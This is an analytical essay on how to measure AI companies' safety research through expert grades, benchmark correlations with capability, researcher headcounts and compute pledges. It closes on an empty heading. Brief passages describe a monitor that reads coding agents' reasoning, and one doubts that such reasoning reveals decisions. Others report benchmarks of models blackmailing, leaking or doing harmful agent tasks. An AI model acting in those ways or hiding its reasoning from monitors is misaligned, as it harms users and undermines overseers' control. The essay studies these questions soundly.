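Experts can judge a new paper before anyone has cited it. The best-known expert grades for AI companies are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance.

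The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. They arranged the evidence by company and indicator and gave it to seven reviewers, who assigned letter grades in the areas they knew about. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them to get a score for each area, then averaged the six area scores.

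Safety research is graded only as part of an area called Existential Safety, where it is one of four indicators. The others are the company's strategy, its monitoring of AI systems used internally, and its support for outside researchers. If the four indicators had equal weight, research would determine about 4% of a company's overall score.

The research indicator is itself a count of papers relevant to extreme risks. It uses a list that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for the website AI Lab Watch and that the institute extended to May 2026. The list leaves out research on hallucinations, among other things.

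| Company | Overall score | Existential Safety grade | Papers listed, 2023–May 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | 28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | 9 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | 4 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0 | No |
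| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0 | No |

OpenAI has a higher Existential Safety grade than Google DeepMind despite having fewer papers on the list. The reviewers may have thought OpenAI's papers were better, or they may have preferred its monitoring or strategy. Readers can't tell which, because the grade covers all four indicators.

Five of the reviewers are professors who work on AI: Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger, Yi Zeng and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Robert Trager directs an AI governance program at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute is worried about extreme risks, and some of the reviewers are well known for the same concern. A panel that cared mainly about fairness might grade the same companies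 differently.

The grades also depend on opinions about which research is worth doing. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A reviewer who thinks engineers can't fix problems they haven't detected would presumably give Anthropic more credit for its interpretability papers. A funder may well want such opinions, but would learn more from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed, though the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

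### How much the grades depend on disclosure

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. This doesn't show that answering raised their scores, since companies with better safety practices may be more willing to describe them. But answers can give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. For example, the institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring AI systems inside the company, but Z.ai reported in the survey that it logs all internal use and checks it for abnormal activity. Without survey answers from Mistral, the reviewers had no way to know whether it does the same.

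Disclosure also counts directly, because one of the six areas is Information Sharing, and one of its indicators is whether the company answered the survey. But leaving out that area doesn't change the order of the companies. Converting the other letter grades to points gives Anthropic about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it stopped answering. Its silence may have contributed, but the reviewers also criticized its weak risk assessments and reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are true. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had called participation by five companies in the previous edition's survey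 a win for transparency. It is a win, but it makes comparisons with companies that don't take part less fair.

The Index is more useful for judging companies' safety practices than their research. To judge the research, an evaluator could take a random sample of each company's papers, remove the authors' names, and have at least two experts rate each paper independently. Suppose one company's 50 papers average 2 out of 5 and another's 30 papers average 4. The second company has fewer papers but more total points (120 to 100). Comparing total points still assumes that a paper rated 4 is worth exactly two papers rated 2, when it might be worth twenty.

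### Testing whether safety scores just track capability

If safety research works, AI systems should become safer, and researchers have built many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to measure this. But a model's score on a safety benchmark can rise simply because the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen. They define safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety progress.

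They took four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores varied more.
3. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capability score, using a method called principal component analysis.
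4. They ranked the models by capability score and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The third step treats each model as a point whose 12 coordinates are its rescaled scores. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and a model's capability score is its position along that direction. This position is a weighted sum of the 12 scores. If there were only two benchmarks, and their scores tended to rise together, each would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would then score 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42, while a model one standard deviation above average on one and one standard deviation below on the other would score 0.71 - 0.71 = 0.

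A single score is a reasonable summary of a model's benchmark results because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The first principal component captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores.

### Spearman's correlation

For the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

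ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order in both rankings, except that two neighbors have swapped places.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

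The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Five models are too few for a reliable test. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, and weaker correlations appear by chance much more often. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures after testing seven models, which suggested that models that were good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

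### Results by type of benchmark

Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores, and a negative one means the opposite. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

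| What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Questions for research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Recognizing what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Bias (three main benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
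| Resisting older attacks, such as misleading wording | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability. Benchmarks that test whether a model knows what is ethical gave opposite results to those that test whether it acts ethically, which makes sense if larger models know more about ethics but are no more inclined to follow it.

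Even two measures of the same property could differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Among chat models, a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets a Brier penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. A company could therefore improve its model's Brier score without improving the model's calibration.

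### What a high correlation shows

A high correlation is a good reason to doubt a company that cites a higher benchmark score as proof of its safety research, because training a larger model might have produced the same gain. Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between training compute and scores on the misconceptions benchmark. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by default.

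But the correlation doesn't show that research contributed nothing. Companies with the largest training budgets may also spend the most on safety. Suppose every company spends a tenth of its budget on training its models to be honest. The most capable models will then tend to be the most honest, even if the honesty training accounts for the whole difference. Successful research could also produce the correlation, because a technique that everyone adopts may work better on larger models. Ren and colleagues recognize this possibility, and suggest that researchers could then move on to other problems.

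A high correlation also doesn't mean that a problem is unimportant. If a medical chatbot's false statements are injuring patients, the chatbot needs to be fixed now, even if next year's model will make fewer mistakes. The case for neglecting the problem depends on how soon the better model will arrive and how much harm will happen in the meantime, and a correlation doesn't measure either.

Ren and colleagues were especially critical of research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One benchmark in this field, GPQA, consists of difficult science questions, so more capable models score higher. But researchers can remove the effect of differences between models by keeping the model fixed and testing whether a new method helps a less knowledgeable supervisor find the right answer. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often abandon rules like this once a benchmark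 becomes popular, as happened in research on corrupted inputs. That is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the supervision methods are useless.

Ren and colleagues make clear that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would measure nothing.

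An evaluator can partly correct for capability by comparing a model with others of similar ability. Suppose models usually score 4 points higher on a safety benchmark for each extra point of capability. If a company's new model gains 3 points of capability and 14 points on the benchmark, capability would account for 12. The remaining 2 are a better starting estimate of what the company's safety work added than the full 14, although they may be noise.

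### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues used models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are now far behind the best. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them in its main analysis. Capability benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not, even if they shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal". The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

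Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, tended to rank models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to mainly test reasoning. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model.

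Well-made safety benchmarks can still agree only weakly with each other, as Desai and colleagues point out. One possible reason is that safety has several parts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained the results best, accounting for 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single ability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model that improves on one benchmark could get worse on another.

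Other results suggest that greater capability doesn't reliably make models behave better. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models tend to misuse dangerous capabilities. It used ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, as a measure of capability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safe behavior. Ren and colleagues had examined ratings from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of alignment.

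Developers' choices also seem to matter. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on which organization made them. When they adjusted for those scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and over half of the variation in how they ranked at resisting jailbreaks. Safety research might explain these differences, but so might different training data or views about what a model should refuse.

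### Whether developers use the research

A developer's use of a safety method in its own systems is stronger evidence of the method's value than a researcher's citation, because the developer has to pay to run it. In 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the AI agents its staff use for coding. According to the Future of Life Institute, a powerful model reads each agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break company rules. The system covers all the standard coding agents that OpenAI uses internally.

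This shows that OpenAI has put research on monitoring into practice, but not how well the monitor works. One of the Index's reviewers doubted that a model's written reasoning reveals how it reaches its decisions. OpenAI could test the monitor by having agents attempt 100 harmful actions in a safe setting. If the monitor caught 85, outsiders would learn more from that result than from knowing that the monitor runs everywhere. They would also need to know the number of false alarms, since staff may ignore a monitor that raises too many.

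Developers are also more likely to adopt research that makes money, such as training on human feedback. They have less reason to adopt a defense that makes a model slower or annoys customers, even if it prevents more harm. An evaluator who counts adopted methods should therefore record each method's drawbacks for the developer, and give more weight to methods that bring no commercial benefit.

### Whether other researchers get the same result

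Replication means repeating a study, preferably with new data, to see whether the result holds. It tests a finding better than citations do, because people can cite a false result for years.

Desai and colleagues partially replicated Ren and colleagues' work, using different models and many more safety benchmarks. Their study supports the finding that some safety benchmarks mainly track capability, but it suggests that bias benchmarks are less distinct from capability than Ren and colleagues judged. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also builds on Ren and colleagues' work, and found that most of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated little with one another. It reused their code and data, which shows that these were useful to others, but an error in the original data would probably affect both studies.

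An evaluator could list an organization's ten most important findings and record how many of them other teams have tried to repeat. Suppose other teams have tested four and confirmed three. The organization's success rate is 75% on the tested findings, and six remain untested. Reporting this as three out of ten would be misleading. Companies can make replication easier by releasing code and models, since outsiders often can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't access.

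### Measuring a fall in unsafe behavior

The most direct evidence that research improves safety is that a deployed model does fewer harmful things than its predecessor on the same test. Wang and colleagues' 2026 results allow some of these comparisons. They gave each model 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, of the kind a user might give an AI agent with access to tools. The harmful-task score is the average fraction of each task's grading criteria that the model met, so a lower score is safer.

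| Earlier and later model | Harmful-task score | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.53, then 0.40 | 54%, then 66% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.69, then 0.49 | 40%, then 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.22, then 0.61 | 47%, then 50% |

OpenAI's later models did less of the harmful work, although they were more capable. Meta's later Llama model did almost three times as much as its predecessor, with little change in its GPQA score. The smaller of the two OpenAI improvements could be chance, since Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on the 44 tasks. The rise for Llama is probably too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the later model being better at using tools, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

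None of this shows that a particular piece of research made OpenAI's models safer, because companies change many things between one model and the next. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one with the new safety method and one without, and give both the same tests. If the harmful-task score fell from 0.50 to 0.30 only in the copy with the method, the method probably caused the drop. The developer should also check how often each copy refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on AgentHarm.

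## Counting the people who do safety research

Outsiders can rarely run the experiments that would show whether a company's research makes its models safer, but they can estimate how many people work on it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, about 600 of them in technical research. Other estimates run to several thousand people, mostly because they include people McAleese left out.

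### How to make a count

A count of safety researchers takes five steps:

1. List the organizations that do safety research.
2. Find the people at each one, using its website, LinkedIn, the author lists of its papers, or someone who works there.
3. Decide which of them count as safety researchers.
4. Convert part-time work into FTEs.
5. Estimate how many people the list misses.

Counting people, like counting papers, requires a definition of what to include. For a 2022 estimate, McAleese counted people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, including engineers and analysts, but not people working on bias or the safety of self-driving cars.

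Converting headcounts to FTEs matters most for short programs. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. A headcount would include all of them, but if each fellowship takes three months of full-time work, they add 500 to 625 FTEs, which is about McAleese's technical total for 2025.

The same person can also be counted twice. McAleese's 2022 list of organizations had a separate entry for people who post on the Alignment Forum. A reader pointed out that four or five of the people who wrote that year's top posts already worked at organizations on the list. McAleese then looked up the forum's recent authors one by one.

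To estimate who is missing, an evaluator can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. It needs two lists of people from separate sources, such as team pages and the authors of safety papers:

total ≈ (names on the first list × names on the second list) ÷ names on both

Suppose 600 names appear on team pages, 300 appear on papers, and 120 appear on both. The team pages include 120 of the 300 authors, or 40%. If they include 40% of all safety researchers, the total is 600 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,500 people. The real number is probably higher, because people at well-known safety organizations are also more likely to publish safety papers, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

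### McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025

McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical work, such as policy and governance. By September 2025 the estimates were 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. After corrections, the technical estimate was 604 FTEs at 67 active organizations.

For each organization, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and published research, then made what McAleese called an intuitive guess. AI companies don't list their safety staff neatly, so McAleese also used their research agendas and publications to estimate the numbers, counting only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. The estimates were 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which together make up 15% of the technical total. The UK government's AI Security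 Institute has 50, more than any of these companies.

The company figures are probably too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. If 200 engineers at a company each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add 20 FTEs that don't appear on any safety team's page.

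Adding up McAleese's entries for active organizations gives the following division by subject:

| Subject | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
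| Other subjects | 38 | 6% |

McAleese named miscellaneous research, language models and interpretability as the three largest subjects. They have the most organizations, but evaluations have more FTEs than language models because three fairly large organizations specialize in evaluations.

Each organization has only one subject, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability. If half of them worked on something else, interpretability would fall to 102 FTEs, about level with evaluations. The division by subject is still a useful check on paper counts. Control accounts for 2% of these FTEs but only 0.4% of the safety papers in the conference tracker, which supports the suspicion that conference papers underrepresent it.

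The non-technical total includes a lot of work that isn't research. Nine of the organizations, with 79 FTEs in total, are advocacy groups such as Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Another 50 FTEs are at the European AI Office, a regulator. McAleese also lists 10 non-technical FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. To estimate how much governance research exists, a reader would need to remove the campaigners and officials from the list.

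### Who is missing from the list

Several readers thought McAleese had missed a lot of people. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said that many academics work on safety outside organizations that call themselves safety organizations. This reader also noted that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some that do call themselves safety organizations, and estimated that the Berkeley center had 18 technical FTEs, not 10. The reader suggested describing the total as the number of people working at AI safety organizations, and McAleese agreed that the post measured that.

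Counts can also be too high. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as having 25 non-technical FTEs, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was about the risks of very powerful AI, which would reduce the count to about 6.

The errors probably don't cancel out. Most of the conference tracker's safety papers from 2026 had no known connection to a safety organization or funder. Many of their authors may work on safety only occasionally, so they would count as fewer FTEs than people, but a list of safety organizations would miss nearly all of them. When a forum user asked in 2024 whether anyone had updated the 2022 total of 400, McAleese replied that safety research in academia had probably grown faster than the new organizations, so the true number could be much higher than any projection from the list.

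### How fast the field is growing

McAleese's technical estimate doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, a growth rate of (600/300)^(1/3) − 1, or 26% a year. But McAleese reports a rate of 21%, which comes from fitting an exponential curve to revised figures for 2010 to 2025. The revised figures cover more years and use a different assumption about the past.

In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organization had grown steadily from almost nothing to its current size, but in 2025 assumed that each had been its current size since it was founded. The 2025 estimate therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year the company began. The revised total for 2015 is about 50. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

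The organizations on McAleese's 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs in total, which replaces the previous figure of 300 for 2022. Raising the early figures makes growth look slower.

| Comparison | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Original 2022 estimate (300) to 2025 estimate (600) | 26% |
| Curve fitted to the revised figures, 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Revised 2022 figure (386) to 2025 figure (604) | 16% |

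The 26% estimate is probably too high, because some of the increase comes from McAleese finding organizations that already existed in 2022. The 16% estimate is probably too low, because it ignores any growth at organizations founded before 2023. The real rate may well be between the two. Measuring it properly would require finding out how many people each organization employed in 2022, perhaps from archived copies of its team page.

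Another reader noticed that the revisions always went up. McAleese's figure for 2016 was under 50 in the 2022 post and over 100 in the 2025 one. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have worked on safety for years, the latest figure is probably also too low, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese replied that the new list included more organizations, as the reader suspected, but that the new assumption about past sizes had also raised the early figures. Since that part of the increase doesn't come from finding missing people, the revisions alone don't justify a correction as large as the reader's.

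Extending the 21% growth rate by a year gives about 730 technical FTEs in 2026. Such projections can be wrong. For example, McAleese's 2022 curve predicted 484 for 2025, about 20% below the later count.

Safety staff may also be growing more slowly than capabilities staff. A third reader estimated that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30% to 40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If capabilities staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by about 10% a year (1.21 ÷ 1.35 = 0.90).

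### Estimates of several thousand

The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page on the field. The estimate includes researchers at the major AI companies and in academia, many of whom McAleese left out. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 100 and 1,500.

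The larger estimate counts people rather than FTEs, so it is compatible with McAleese's. If 600 people work on safety full time and another 2,400 spend a sixth of their time on it, the field has 3,000 people but only 1,000 FTEs. The headcount is more useful to someone recruiting conference speakers, and the FTE count to a funder who wants to know how much work gets done.

### Safety teams inside companies

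People inside AI companies occasionally mention the size of a safety team. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had about 20 people. The team existed from July 2023 to May 2024. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that the number of people at the company working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The 30 presumably included people outside Superalignment. McAleese's estimate of 15 for OpenAI in 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's lower figure.

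These numbers are hard to compare over time because companies reorganize. Suppose a company dissolves a safety team of 20. Five people leave, and the other 15 join product groups, where they spend 40% of their time on safety. A count by team name would fall from 20 to zero, while a count of the former members who stayed would give 15. The company has 6 full-time equivalents working on safety (15 × 0.4). Moving safety researchers into product groups may help them get their methods into products, but it makes them harder to count.

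A merger can inflate the count instead. If the company had combined its 20 safety researchers with 60 people who tune models for customers into a "safety and post-training" group, an outsider might have counted 80 safety researchers, although nobody's work had changed. Counting by team can also miss research done before a team was created. McAleese's entry for Meta begins in 2025 with a team called "superintelligence alignment and safety", so any earlier safety research at Meta counts as zero.

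Asking people how they spend their time would be better. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers divide their time, among other things. Every few months, a company could ask its research staff what fraction of their hours went to safety, using a written definition, and add up the answers. The result wouldn't depend on the organization chart, although staff might exaggerate if they knew the company planned to publish it.

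### Researchers who work with AI

When AI does part of the work, even a perfect count of people is a weaker measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development AI carries out, with an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and people only supervise.

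Economists usually study automation with O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but Epoch AI considers its tasks much too broad for tracking AI research. Anthropic made its own list. As described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, it built the index as follows:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
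2. It arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Its model Claude investigated how the company does each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
4. A separate copy of Claude, acting as a grader, assigned each a level on the scale.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that more than 90% of the work was at least collaborative and none was fully autonomous.

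Such a rapid rise is unlikely to be just an error in grading, but the 26% figure is less certain. Claude both described the work and graded it, so Anthropic should have people grade a random sample and publish how often they agree. Written records may also leave out some of what people do, such as discussing what experiment to try next, which would make Claude's share look larger than it is. The index covers all AI research and development, so AI may lead more or less than 26% of the safety work. There is slight evidence that it leads more, because safety took about 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself, compared with 6% for AI research overall.

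The index doesn't show how much more each researcher gets done. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In a company poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI, according to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

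A team of 100 safety researchers could therefore count as 100 FTEs, as 400 if the poll is right and applies to them, or as 700 if an agent hour counts the same as a human hour. The 700 figure is the least convincing, because Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much people can use agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. The 400 figure relies on people's guesses about how productive they would be without AI. It seems best to keep 100 as the headcount and report AI use separately.

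AI also makes trends in headcount harder to interpret, because it can now do some of the work that often goes to junior researchers, such as rerunning the code behind a published paper to check its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the standard test of it fifteen months later. Junior positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. A safety team could stop growing, or even shrink, while doing more research.

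The safety share of staff can also be misleading if AI helps some researchers more than others. Chan and colleagues worry that automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. If AI doubled the output of the invented lab's 100 safety researchers and quadrupled that of its other 900 research staff, safety would still make up 10% of the staff but only about 5% of the work (200 out of 3,800).

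There is some evidence of how much capabilities research has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI's help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also doesn't show whether safety research sped up as much.

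Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how a company splits its research spending between capital, such as chips, and people. Suppose a safety team spends $20 million a year on salaries and $20 million on computing power, then raises its computing budget to $80 million to run more AI agents. Its headcount stays the same, but capital rises from 50% of its spending to 80%.

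## Measuring how much computing power goes to safety research

A company's compute records would show a safety team quadrupling its computing budget, which a headcount would miss. Few outsiders see those records, so the public's information comes mostly from a promise OpenAI made in 2023, a figure Anthropic published in 2026, and outside estimates of each company's total compute.

### Why measure compute?

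AI companies have fewer chips than their researchers would like to use, so chips that a safety team is using are unavailable to other teams. How a company divides its compute is therefore fairly good evidence of its priorities, and probably better than its publications, which also depend on what it keeps secret. According to Wheatley, Anthropic tracks compute partly to see where developers focus their efforts and how this changes.

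Compute is also easier to record than people's time. The software that assigns jobs to chips has to track which chips each job uses, but researchers rarely log how many hours they spend on safety. A company also can't easily hide a large number of chips, because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a company's total, though they can't see what the chips are used for.

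The measure's main weakness is that some safety work needs very little compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly represent the effort that goes into it. A company could dismiss everyone who works on safety theory or policy, and its compute figures would hardly change.

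The compute figure can also fall when the research improves. Suppose a team finds a way to test a model for deception in 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 10,000. If it runs the same tests as before, it will use 90% less compute and learn just as much.

Another difficulty is that safety researchers often study models that other teams trained. Suppose a company spends 30 million GPU-hours training a model and its safety team spends 1 million studying it. It seems right to credit safety with only the 1 million, even though the study required the model, because the company would have trained the model anyway. But if the safety team trains a model purely to study it, such as one trained to be deceptive, that training should count as safety research.

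### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. The article relied on about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment.

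One of the sources said nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team didn't know, for example, whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of its compute in the fourth year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
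| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Giving 20% every year would take four times as much compute as giving 5% every year. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the end, it could give safety research almost nothing until July 2026 and still keep its promise.

People also disagreed about who was supposed to get the compute. OpenAI's announcement introduced the new team and the 20% together, and many people assumed the compute was for the team. But it also said that the goal was to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) and that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Later in 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company and was still upholding it.

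That answer makes the promise much easier to keep. Suppose that in one year the Superalignment team used 2 units of compute, other teams used 3 on the same problem, and the rest of the company used 16 on making its current chatbots safer. OpenAI's total would be 2 units if only the team's compute counted, 5 if all work on superintelligence counted, and 21 if all safety work counted. Only the last total would satisfy a promise of 20 units a year.

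The phrase "secured to date" is vague too, because it could mean the chips OpenAI was using or all the chips it had a contract to use later. Either way, the pledge was for a fixed amount, while OpenAI's capacity kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, it came to about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. Its share of the computation would have been even smaller, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

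OpenAI's promise was worded too loosely for an outsider to be sure whether the company broke it. The team almost certainly got far less compute than it expected. Kahn's sources agreed on this, and Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. But by the most lenient reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the promised compute, on any safety work it likes. A promise of at least 5 million H100-hours in each of the next four years, for projects that meet a published definition, would have been much easier to check.

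### Requests that the company turns down

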